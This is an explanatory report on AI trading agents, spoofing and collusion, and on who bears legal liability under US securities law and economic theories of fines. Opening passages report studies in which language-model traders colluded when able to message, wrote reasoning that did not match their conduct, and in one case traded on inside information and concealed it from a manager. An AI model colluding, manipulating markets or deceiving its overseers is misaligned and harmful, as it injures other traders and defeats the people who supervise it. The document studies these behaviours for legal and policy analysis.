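*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which language models bought and sold in a simulated auction. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a simulated regulator reduced the collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

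### Reasoning that does not match the conduct

The reasoning that language models write out before they act often does not match what they do, so it may be less reliable evidence than the emails investigators found in the Athena case. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and some other models did so in up to 16 percent, but Tran and Yu found that only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When they let trading models exchange messages, one model proposed acting together in about four-fifths of its messages, but it never threatened its partner and did not respond when the partner stopped cooperating.

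*Faithful yet Collusive*, a study described by Ren and colleagues, measured separately how much models colluded and how accurately their stated reasoning reflected their decisions. The most collusive model openly wrote that it meant to cooperate, but its reasoning was otherwise a poor guide to its decisions. The model whose stated reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator could not reliably detect collusion by reading only the models' reasoning.

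In another experiment that Ren and colleagues summarize, researchers made GPT-4 the trader at a simulated firm, put it under pressure and gave it inside information. More often than not, it traded on the information, and it generally concealed this from its manager. Even the firmest warning against illegal trading did not quite eliminate the behavior. GPT-4 is an old model, so these results are a poor guide to how often current systems would do the same. The experiment also differs from the spoofing simulations because the model had an explanation of the situation in words and gave its manager a false account of the trade.

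An investigator who treats a model's reasoning like a trader's emails could therefore accuse a harmless system or clear a harmful one. Tran and Yu's test avoids this problem by measuring what an agent does after a rival cheats. But it requires a copy of the agent and a realistic simulation of the market, and no simulation can fully reproduce the firms on a live exchange.

### A bug, a learned strategy or a plan

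Suppose three firms' programs all place large buy orders, wait for the price to rise, sell their shares and cancel the orders. At the first firm, a programming error cancels orders that the firm wanted to keep. The second firm trained its program to make a profit, and the program learned to spoof, as Byrd's did. At the third, a manager designed the training in the hope that it would produce a spoofer. The exchange's data and the harm to other traders could be the same in all three cases.

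| | Bug | Learned strategy nobody chose | Strategy a person wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software work as its developers designed it? | No | Yes, but they did not foresee the result | Yes |
| Does the conduct serve the program's goal? | Only by accident | Usually | Yes |
| What should stop it? | Correcting the code | Changing the reward, the available actions or the training market | The same changes, if the firm is willing to make them |
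| Where is the best evidence? | Code, test logs and installation records | Records of the reward and training runs | Messages, and training choices with no honest purpose |

A bug is usually the easiest case to recognize. Knight's router kept sending orders that served no purpose for the firm, and engineers could point to the code missing from the eighth server. A learned strategy may have no faulty line of code. If developers delete the program and retrain it with the same reward in the same market, they may well get the same strategy again.

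Over-pruning bias falls between a bug and a learned strategy. The code runs as written and the firm profits, but the program's estimates of its options are wrong, and a better training method would correct them. A firm could reasonably call this a technical defect, even though nothing has malfunctioned the way Knight's router did.

It is harder to tell whether someone planned a learned strategy, because a manager can get the desired result without writing it down. Retraining the program could provide some evidence. If the strategy appears repeatedly under an ordinary profit goal, it is weak evidence that anyone wanted it. It would be more suspicious if it appeared only after the firm had trained the program in an unusual way. In Tran and Yu's experiments, for example, small language models learned to wage a costly price war only after the researchers had forced price cuts into their training,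 so finding that habit in a similar model would suggest that somebody had put it there.

The manager could also train many versions and keep the most profitable. In Byrd's simulation, the manager would have chosen a spoofer, since it earned far more than any honest trader. The program and its training records would be the same whether or not the manager knew why that version was so profitable.

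## Whose intent counts when an AI agent trades

When a manager keeps a spoofing program without knowing why it makes money, a prosecutor has to look for intent elsewhere. A professional trading firm employs the people who chose, trained and ran the program. But in 2026, several US brokers began letting retail investors connect an AI agent built by one company to an account held at another, so the relevant knowledge may be spread among people who have never dealt with each other.

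Suppose an investor gives an agent access to a $50,000 account and tells it to make as much money as it can. The agent buys shares in a thinly traded company, places large buy orders that push the price up, sells its shares and cancels the orders. The US ban on spoofing covers futures, so the SEC would probably rely on Rule 10b-5 or section 9(a)(2). It would have to prove scienter, or a purpose of inducing others to trade, but nobody told the agent to trade this way.

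### Five candidates

| Candidate | Main legal route | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | None | Software is not a legal person |
| The investor | Direct liability for the trades | The investor asked only for profit and may never have seen the orders |
| The broker | Aiding and abetting, or failure to supervise | Both usually depend on a violation by another person |
| A firm that uses an agent for its own trading | Liability for what its employees did and intended | Perhaps no employee had the required state of mind |
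| The agent's developer | Aiding and abetting | The developer may not know how customers' agents trade |

Section 20(e) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC charge someone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to "another person" in breaking the law. If the investor in the example had no guilty intent, the investor committed no fraud, and the broker and the developer had no fraud to assist. Federal criminal law partly closes this gap by punishing anyone who willfully causes another person to do what would be a crime if they did it themselves. A developer who built an agent to manipulate prices through unsuspecting customers could not use the customers' innocence as a defense. But prosecutors would find it hard to prove willfulness if the developer had trained the agent only to make money.

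The SEC's power to punish poor supervision has a similar limit, because it mostly depends on someone else's violation. The SEC can sanction a broker for failing reasonably to supervise "another person" who commits a violation and is subject to the broker's supervision. An AI agent is not a person, and a customer who trades from home is not normally subject to the broker's supervision in the way an employee is. The CFTC's supervision rule goes further by imposing a control-based duty. Registered firms must diligently supervise how their staff and agents handle accounts, and the CFTC can charge a breach without showing that anyone committed another offence.

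### Why software has no intent to pass on

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had arranged. The Court reasoned that a company could be held responsible for the knowledge and purposes of people acting within the authority it had given them. A company can act only through people, and without such a rule it could keep the profit when they broke the law for its benefit and leave them with the blame. The Commodity Exchange Act has a similar rule for futures cases. It treats the act of any official, agent or "other person" working for a company as the company's own if the act is within the scope of that work.

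These rules transfer a state of mind that somebody already has. When JPMorgan's traders placed orders they meant to cancel, the CFTC could treat their intent as the bank's. If software placed the same orders without any employee knowing, there would be no human intent to transfer.

Despite the name, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which agency arises when "one person" agrees that "another person" will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. A program cannot give that consent, and a comment elsewhere in the *Restatement* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court would therefore look at the user's state of mind, as it would if the user had typed the orders by hand.

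Kolt still finds agency law useful as a guide. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An employee would understand that this instruction did not authorize fraud, but the user cannot be sure an AI agent will observe the same unstated limits. Employers usually deal with this problem through incentives, monitoring and punishment, but Kolt argues that these may work badly on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

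Lawmakers could treat software like an employee anyway. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes making companies answer for algorithms they control and benefit from, much as they answer for staff. This would work well for offences defined only by conduct. For fraud, a court would still need to decide whether the algorithm had the equivalent of an intent to deceive, which computer scientists have been trying to define.

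### Asking what the agent would have done otherwise

Most of these definitions compare what an agent did with what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. If the agent in the example would not have placed its buy orders unless they could raise the price, it intended to raise the price. The test assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for how good the results are. For a trading agent, utility might be profit.

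In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refined this approach because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version could imply that an agent intended something it did not believe it could influence. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the insurance. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen.

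People also act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore works with sets of outcomes. It also works with sets of settings, where a setting is one possible combination of the chance events outside the agent's control. An agent that chooses action *a* intends to cause outcomes *o* in setting *e* if there is a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *o*, and a set of settings *W* that includes *e*, for which all of the following are true:

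1. Action *a* causes *Y* in the settings *W*.
2. For some other action *a′*, EU(*a′*, with *Y* guaranteed in *W*) ≥ EU(*a*), where EU is expected utility.
3. No smaller version of *Y* or *W* would be enough to satisfy the second condition.

The second condition is that the agent would have been just as happy to do something else if it got *Y* anyway. The third excludes side effects. The newsletter that Alice receives after donating doesn't count as intended, because she would make the same choice without it.

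### Two agents that cancel most of their orders

Two trading agents might each cancel 98 percent of their orders. The first has 1,000 shares to sell. It places a buy order for 50,000 shares, which leads other traders to bid the price up by three cents, then sells its shares for an extra $30 and cancels the order. After paying $1 for messages to the exchange, it gains $29. The second agent is a market maker that places the same buy order to buy the shares and resell them for slightly more. It usually cancels because the market has moved, but it makes an average of $40 per order after the same $1 cost. Its orders also push the price up, which doesn't help it because it has nothing to sell yet.

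| | Bluffing agent | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from placing the order | $29 | $40 |
| Gain from placing no order, if the price rise were guaranteed | $30 | $0 |
| Gain from placing no order, if the same purchases were guaranteed | $0 | $41 |
| Outcome the agent intends | The price rise | The purchases |

If the price were certain to rise anyway, the bluffing agent would do slightly better without its order, so by this definition it intends the price rise. For the market maker, the price rise is a side effect, like Alice's car. The two cancel orders at the same rate, but this doesn't affect the result.

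This finding would help to prove manipulation, but spoofing in futures depends on an intent to cancel, which is harder to establish this way. When the bluff is compared with placing no order at all, canceling is not what makes it worthwhile, so the third condition rules out an intent to cancel. An investigator would have to compare the bluff with placing the order and leaving it open. Suppose somebody would fill the open order by selling the agent 50,000 shares just before the price fell by a cent, costing it $500. If the agent could be certain that the order would never trade, leaving it open would be as good as canceling, so the agent intends the order not to trade.

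The market maker also sometimes cancels an order to avoid a bad trade, but it intends to avoid trading on that order only in the settings where the market has moved against it, while the bluffing agent intends this in every setting. The court in Coscia's case drew much the same distinction between his large orders and orders whose owners wanted them to trade if some condition was met.

Ward and colleagues say their definition concerns the reasons for an action, as distinct from an intention about the future. The spoofing ban concerns an intention about the future, because the trader must already intend to cancel the order when placing it. An investigator can still apply the definition by treating the agent's whole strategy, from placing the order to canceling it, as a single decision, but a court might not accept this.

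### What the test needs, and where it breaks down

To fill in the table for a real agent, an investigator would need to know what it was trying to maximize, which alternatives it had and how it expected the market to respond. If the agent learned by trial and error, its training records may show the reward. A language model told to "make money" has no such reward to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioral version of their definition, which they apply to both language models and agents trained with rewards. An investigator could put a copy of the agent in a simulated market where the price rises whatever the agent does, and see whether it stops placing the large orders.

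The two versions are sure to agree only if the agent adapts perfectly when circumstances change, and many trained programs don't. A program that always had to bluff to raise the price during training might keep bluffing even when the price rise was guaranteed, and the test would wrongly clear it. Retraining the copy in the changed market would give it a chance to adapt, but the investigator would then be testing a slightly different program from the one that traded.

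The answer also depends on which causes and effects the investigator includes. The agent's orders raise the price because they give other traders a false belief about demand. If the agent's model of the market includes that belief, the agent intends to create it, since intermediate steps toward a goal count as intended. But an agent that learned by trial and error may connect its orders directly with higher prices and not represent other traders at all. It would then intend to raise the price without intending to deceive anyone, and scienter requires intent to deceive. Ward and colleagues make a similar point with the example of Louis, who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

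Two existing formal accounts of intent also leave out side effects like the loss of Alice's car. An agent that dumps a large holding might be certain to mislead other traders even if its plan doesn't depend on misleading them. English-speaking lawyers call this oblique intent, and criminal courts can sometimes treat a nearly certain side effect as intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds this category to both accounts. Investigators can apply it without knowing the agent's utility function. It could also cover honest trading, since a pension fund selling a large holding may be almost certain to push the price down.

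In a companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton chose not to fully formalize the definitions. Ashton thinks the law should depend as little as possible on how a particular AI system works, and a fully formal definition would tie it to one kind of system and one theory of causation. Less formal definitions are easier for a court to use, but they leave experts more room to disagree about whether an agent meets them.

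A developer's own account of its model could also matter. Suppose a developer tested a model in a simulated market, found that it kept placing misleading orders despite warnings, and published a report calling the model's conduct reckless. The report would not make the developer reckless in the legal sense, but the developer, or a trading firm that had read the report, would find it harder to say later that nobody could have expected an agent to behave that way.

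### Blaming the person who released it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness, which needs no finding about intent and which an investigator could apply to the people who put the agent in the market. It depends on how much likelier their choice made the bad outcome, reduced if the safer choice would have cost more:

blame = (probability with the actual choice − probability with the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ *N*

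Suppose a firm's agent has a 10 percent chance of misleading the market this year, and a cap on its orders would reduce that to 2 percent but cost $300,000. The firm's blame for leaving out the cap, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on *N*, a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less the costs reduce the blame. If *N* is $1 million, the blame is 0.08 × 0.7, or 0.056. If *N* is $10 million, it is 0.08 × 0.97, or about 0.078. If the firm had several alternatives, its blame is the highest figure that any of them gives.

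The calculation resembles the one a court makes in a negligence case, when it compares a precaution's cost with the risk it would remove. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation leaves out how bad the outcome would be. A firm would get the same score for risking a brief dip in one stock as for risking a crash, if the probabilities and costs were the same. They also concede that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective.

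### What the programmer knew in *Quoine*

Courts have already had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. Quoine ran the exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off outside price data. B2C2's program then offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, an emergency price its programmer had entered in case market data ran out. Quoine's system automatically bought ether at about that price for customers whose accounts it was closing out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

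Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The majority held that a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, has no knowledge, so the judges looked at what the programmer knew from writing the program until the trades took place. The programmer had chosen the emergency price deliberately but had not known that anyone would accept it by mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, no such trader would have taken the price seriously.

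The majority's approach would have worked well in Coscia's case, since he told his programmer exactly what he wanted, but it works badly for an agent that found its own strategy. The people who trained that agent may know only the goal they set. The period the court considered is still useful, because if an agent has traded for months, everything its developers learned from tests and complaints before the disputed trade could count as their knowledge. However, the case concerned a mistake in a contract, and a court deciding whether someone committed fraud might consider a different period or a different person.

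### Holding people responsible without finding intent

Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) proposes a legal test that varies with how much control people have over a system. When people supervise the system and can understand its decisions, courts would apply the ordinary rules on intent. When the system acts alone or nobody can explain its decisions, courts would focus more on whether the people behind it were careless in releasing it. Bathaee opposes strict liability for everyone because it would discourage useful systems along with dangerous ones.

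Current law gives firms an awkward incentive not to examine their agents, because a firm that never does so can more easily claim ignorance. Bathaee's scale would reverse that incentive by making such a firm easier to sue. However, it is hard to decide what counts as supervision. An employee can watch a screen while an agent sends thousands of orders a second, but can't stop a bad one in time.

In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri suggests a similar scale for US securities law, based on the system's purpose, its autonomy and how closely people supervise it. In the examples, which concern company disclosures, a company that let an autonomous system prepare share offering documents without meaningful safeguards would face strict liability. A company that used AI to help draft routine reports under close human supervision would be liable only if it acted with scienter.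 A trading agent that chooses its own orders would presumably fall toward the strict end, although Choudhuri warns against blanket liability for behavior that users and developers could not have foreseen.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people who build and use AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for the program's intent. Where an offence requires intent, a court could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. In their view, nobody should be able to escape a duty by replacing an employee with software. The argument is strong for compensation and civil penalties, but harder to accept in a criminal case, where a prison sentence would rest on an admittedly fictional intention.

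The *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act, a U.S. Senate bill, went further than either. It would have treated anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model as having whatever scienter, other state of mind or negligence the securities laws required for the model's conduct, unless that person had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent that conduct. Written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations could have counted as such steps.

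The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, read the bill as strict liability. The bill's exception for reasonable steps makes it milder than that. In effect, a firm would have been liable for fraud by its AI model if its controls were inadequate, and the firm would apparently have had to prove that they were adequate. A firm that had only been careless would still have legally committed fraud, which could raise the maximum civil penalty per violation fivefold.

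Cato objected mainly on economic grounds, arguing that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that this is rarely the company that supplies the model. A brokerage that uses a general-purpose model has a compliance department and knows what it is trading. Even an individual can get legal advice about a specific plan for less than a supplier would spend guarding against every possible violation. Cato also feared that plaintiffs would pursue the supplier because it had the most money, and that the bill would eliminate the Supreme Court's requirement of intent.

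The objection is convincing when a supplier's customer decides to commit fraud. But the bill's wording applies most naturally to the trading firm that deploys the model, which is often the party Cato says should bear the risk. The argument about individuals also assumes that they know what they are about to do, but the investor who asked an agent to make money had no specific plan to show a lawyer. The developer may be better placed than the broker to train agents not to spoof, since it can do so once for all its customers, while the broker can more easily notice spoof orders.

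The 2023 bill got no further than a committee hearing in February 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on August 6. According to PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, the bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI, and would confirm that the securities laws still apply when AI is used. The summary does not mention a deemed state of mind, so the sponsors may have dropped or softened that provision.

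### Agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

On June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its accounts to AI agents, seven House Democrats asked the SEC who would be responsible for what the agents did. This kind of trading had barely existed a year earlier (Miczulski, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*). In their letter, Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues asked 13 questions, including what liability developers bear, whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) also mentions the legal responsibilities of "AI agents themselves", though they have none under current law.

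The lawmakers were reacting partly to brokers' disclaimers. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares several of them:

| Platform | What the terms tell customers | Feature that could provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | They bear all the risk of an agent's trades; Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agent | Staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did |
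| Public | They alone must judge whether a strategy suits them and check the instructions | They approve each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, through Composer | They make the final decision on every trade | Finder mentions departures from the AI-generated strategy, which are at the customer's own risk |

These terms mainly determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad trade, not who broke the law. A customer's agreement to bear every loss does not mean the customer intended to deceive anyone. A broker also cannot contract out of its own duties to the SEC, because the Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with it. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker remains responsible for the controls on orders it sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI agent decided to place them.

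The disclaimers could even become evidence of what a broker knew. The House letter quotes warnings that agentic trading involves "significant risk" and says that brokers acknowledge agents may misinterpret instructions or behave unexpectedly. A broker that prints this warning knows that something could go wrong, but not necessarily that a particular customer's agent is placing false orders. A court would probably want evidence of something closer to that specific knowledge before it called the broker reckless.

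The features in the table could help show what the investor knew. If Robinhood's records contained only an instruction to make money, they would support the investor's claim of innocence. If an investor at Public had approved an agent whose written plan included placing and canceling large orders, that approval would weaken the claim. Robinhood also notifies customers of every trade, but spoofing depends mainly on orders that never become trades, so a customer could read every notification and miss the pattern.

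Before the letter, Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". The personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026) points out in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that this works if a broker builds the agent itself. It is much less clear who deployed an agent that one company built, a second admitted to its platform and a customer switched on. The FAIRR Act's 2023 wording has the same ambiguity, because "causes to be deployed" might cover all three. The reasonable steps it describes would also suit a firm better than a retail investor, who is unlikely to have compliance policies in writing.

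The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. The blog had found no public reply by August 13, and none appears to have followed. This is not unusual, since the signatories belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer. Atkins was speaking for himself, so the principle he stated does not bind the SEC.

Until the SEC says more, the investor's legal position could change as soon as someone notices the orders. If the broker's surveillance staff tell the investor that the agent seems to be misleading other traders, and the investor leaves it running, the investor may be reckless, which could be enough for fraud under Rule 10b-5. The broker would also know about the conduct, and if it kept sending the orders to the exchange, the SEC could accuse it of assisting another person's violation.

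## Arguments for and against judging AI trading by its harm

When an AI agent drives up the price of a thinly traded stock, people who buy at the inflated price lose money even if the investor, broker and developer meant no harm. A harm-based rule would make somebody pay for that loss regardless of intent. Economists have worked out how large the payment should be, but legal scholars are less sure that such a rule would work in automated markets, where a small error can spread between exchanges in seconds and the damage is hard to measure.

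### Fines that depend on detection

The economists Gary Becker, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell helped develop the theory of how large a fine should be. The theory starts from external harm, which is harm to anyone other than the person or firm that causes it. A firm that never pays for external harm may take risks that harm others more than they benefit the firm. If the firm expects to pay a fine equal to the harm, it will take only the risks whose benefits outweigh that harm.

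Regulators miss some violations, so a fine equal to the harm would be too low on average. The theory corrects for this by dividing by the chance of detection:

fine = external harm ÷ probability of detection

Suppose one firm's agent malfunctions in full view of the market and costs other traders $10 million. Detection is certain, so the fine should be $10 million. Another firm's agent manipulates prices and also costs other traders $10 million, but it spreads its orders over several exchanges, and regulators detect only one such scheme in ten. The second firm's fine should be $100 million, because with a one-in-ten chance of being fined, it would pay $10 million on average, the same as the first firm.

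Concealment can therefore justify a much heavier sanction without any finding of intent. The SEC reasoned similarly in its 2006 statement on corporate penalties. In this example, the gap happens to match the one between the SEC's lowest and highest penalty tiers, although those tiers don't depend on the odds of detection.

The formula doesn't distinguish between a violation that somebody hid and one that was simply hard to see. Citadel Securities' wrong order marks went unnoticed for five years, though nobody had concealed them. If they had caused measurable losses, the formula would have set a higher fine per dollar of loss than for Knight's failure, which the whole market could see. The $100 million fine would also apply to an agent that learned to manipulate prices without its owner's knowledge, if regulators catch only a tenth of such cases.

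A firm that discovers its own hidden manipulation has little reason to report it under this formula. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $10 million on average. If it reports itself, detection is certain, so the fine is also $10 million. The regulator would have to fine self-reporting firms somewhat less to make reporting worthwhile.

The probability of catching a scheme is also hard to estimate, because regulators don't see the cases they miss. If they catch one scheme in twenty, the fine should be $200 million, and if they catch one in five, it should be $50 million. Investigators cost money, so a regulator might be tempted to catch fewer offenders and fine each one more. But if it caught only one in a thousand, the fine would be $10 billion, which few trading firms could pay.

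### Why a firm's own loss doesn't count

Knight lost more than $460 million on its unwanted trades, but the formula excludes that loss. The fine is meant to make a firm consider costs it would otherwise ignore, and a firm already has reason to care about its own losses. If a malfunction costs the firm $50 million and other traders $10 million, the fine should be $10 million, because a $60 million fine would make the firm pay for its own loss twice.

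This makes Knight's $12 million penalty look less lenient than it does when compared with the trading loss. Whether the amount was right depends on how much Knight cost other people, which the SEC did not estimate.

Exchange rules can shift a firm's loss onto other traders. When Goldman's software sent mistaken option orders to the market, other traders made profitable deals at Goldman's expense. Yadav (2016) points out in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that the other traders took the loss instead when the exchanges agreed to unwind trades. A trader who lost only a windfall may deserve little sympathy, but one who had already made a second trade to offset the option could be left with a real loss after the option trade was unwound.

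A firm's trading loss can also hurt outsiders if it makes the firm fail. Clients may lose access to their accounts for a time, and lenders may not get all their money back. This external harm is usually much smaller than the trading loss.

### Care, and how much to trade

Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes in an accident, while negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create.

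Suppose a firm runs an agent in one market, where an accident would cost other traders $10 million. The firm can test the agent in a simulated market and can also hire a second team to monitor it.

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tests | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Tests and a second team | $500,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $700,000 |

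Tests alone give the lowest total. The second team would cost another $300,000 and prevent only $200,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay the amount in the last column, so it chooses tests alone. Under negligence, a court that made the same calculation would require tests. The firm would spend $200,000 on tests and owe nothing for accidents. If it skipped them, it would expect to pay $1 million. Both rules therefore lead to the same precautions.

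Negligence and strict liability differ in how much trading they encourage. If the agent earns $500,000 a year before the costs of tests and accidents, a firm under negligence pays $200,000 for the tests, keeps $300,000 and continues trading. Under strict liability, it also pays an average of $400,000 a year for accidents, so it would lose $100,000 a year and stops trading. Stopping is the better result if the firm's earnings reflect everything the trading is worth to society, because the trading costs $100,000 more than it brings in.

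A court could in theory find that trading in a particular market at all was negligent, but courts usually consider how carefully someone acted, not how often. This matters for AI agents because a firm can copy a tested program into hundreds of markets for very little money. Each copy might meet the standard of care while the total expected harm grows with the number of copies.

Shavell's comparison leaves out several practical problems. It assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 4% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $400,000. It also assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run, and it does not account for how losses are divided between rich and poor people.

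Under existing law, courts would not readily apply strict liability to algorithmic trading. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and algorithms already carry out much of the trading on US exchanges. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. A common activity can do more total harm than a rare one, so being common seems a poor reason to exempt firms from strict liability.

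### Firms that cannot pay

Strict liability works poorly against a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this situation. If the firm in the table has only $3 million, that is the most it can lose. Without tests, it has a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $300,000. With tests, it pays $200,000 and still has a 4% chance of losing $3 million, an expected total of $320,000, so it does slightly better by not testing.

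Under a negligence rule, the same firm would test, because spending $200,000 on tests would remove all its liability, while skipping them would cost it $300,000 on average. But if the firm had less than $2 million to lose, it would skip the tests under either rule.

In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, the comparison reverses and the firm takes more care under strict liability. Trading firms' precautions mostly cost money. However, the $3 million firm still prefers not to test under strict liability if the $200,000 comes out of its assets, so the result seems to depend on the details.

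A regulator could require trading firms to hold more capital or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement can improve firms' decisions but may also shut out some firms that have few assets but ought to be trading. Insurance tends to make firms more careful when the insurer can see how careful they are and charge careless ones more, but it weakens their incentive to take care when the insurer can't see this. An insurer can check the order limits on a conventional program fairly easily, but may find it hard to judge whether months of training have taught an agent to mislead other traders.

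A harm-based rule is even harder to apply to retail investors. An agent with access to a $50,000 account could cause losses many times that amount, and few of its victims would recover anything from the investor. The rule would then need to make the broker or the developer liable, or nobody would have enough money at stake.

### The case for asking about harm

On November 30, 2018, the CFTC lost a manipulation case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson. It had argued that their intent made their trades manipulative, but the court also wanted proof that the trades had produced an artificial price or made the market less efficient. Fletcher uses the case in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* to argue that US regulators rely too heavily on intent.

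Fletcher writes about open-market manipulation, which uses genuine trades and no false statements. Examples include aggressive short selling and large trades just before the market closes, like Athena's. Fletcher argues that looking only at the trader's purpose "conflates scienter with harm", because it treats proof of a bad motive as proof of harm to the market. Traders can try to move a price and fail, or distort it badly for reasons that investigators cannot reconstruct.

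Fletcher would therefore require regulators to show one of two kinds of harm. A trader can harm market efficiency by interfering with the market's ability to find an accurate price. Warning signs are a dominant trader, sharp price swings, or few other people trading. A trader can also harm market integrity by creating conditions that unfairly reduce other traders' chances of success and transfer their wealth to the manipulator. This second kind of harm would cover a scheme that cheats people even if economists cannot measure its effect on the price.

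Fletcher's test would require regulators to prove both intent and harm. Athena's trading would probably meet it, because the firm dominated the market just before the close and the SEC had evidence of the firm's purpose. Shearer and Rauterberg's simulated trader, which learned to move a benchmark without being told to, is a harder case. If no human had a manipulative purpose, no one would be liable under the test.

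The case for dropping intent altogether also depends on the claim that nobody can reliably determine what a machine intended. The formal definitions of intent require information about an agent's goals and expectations, which a harm-based rule does not need. Such a rule treats a bug, a learned strategy and a deliberate plan alike if they do the same damage, and the regulator does not have to prove fault.

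Judging AI trading by its harm also removes the incentive that an intent test gives firms not to examine their agents. If a firm has to pay for the harm whether or not it examined its agents, testing them can only help it avoid paying.

Ward and colleagues' behavioral test can reveal something about an AI agent's aims, so the question of its intent is not unanswerable. A more serious objection to a rule based on harm alone is that regulators currently use intent to tell manipulation from honest trading that also moves prices, such as a pension fund's large sale. Such a rule would need another way to exclude honest trades, perhaps by counting only losses from a false signal, the kind of effect that Article 12 of the EU's rules targets.

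### Yadav's case against all three standards

Yadav argues that intent, negligence and strict liability all fail in automated markets because people have to program algorithms before they know what the market will do. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, and the connections between exchanges can make a small error very expensive.

For familiar schemes such as spoofing, Yadav expects intent to become easier to prove, because investigators can examine the orders and the code. A test based on intent works less well when a legitimate strategy disrupts other traders. A firm looking for the best price may send and cancel huge numbers of orders because waiting would be more costly, while other firms pay to handle the extra traffic. Because many firms do this, no single firm's code stands out as fraudulent. A firm that wants to profit from disruption can therefore choose such a method and avoid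 the ones that regulators recognize.

Yadav describes a 2014 case in which FINRA examined Citadel Securities for sending bursts of 10,000 orders a second, none of which traded. The firm said it had sent the orders by mistake, and regulators accepted this, but some commentators did not. Under a harm-based rule, it would be largely irrelevant whether the orders were a mistake, and FINRA would instead have to estimate the losses they caused others.

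Yadav argues that a negligence standard fails because a firm can take reasonable care and still cause a disaster. In February 2011, Apple's share price fell from $360 to $349 in four minutes without a clear explanation, briefly removing almost $10 billion from the company's market value. Regulators could tolerate more errors, but firms would then have less reason to prevent them. If regulators instead set a very strict standard, they would have more violations than they could pursue, and firms that had spent heavily on precautions might take bigger risks to recover the money.

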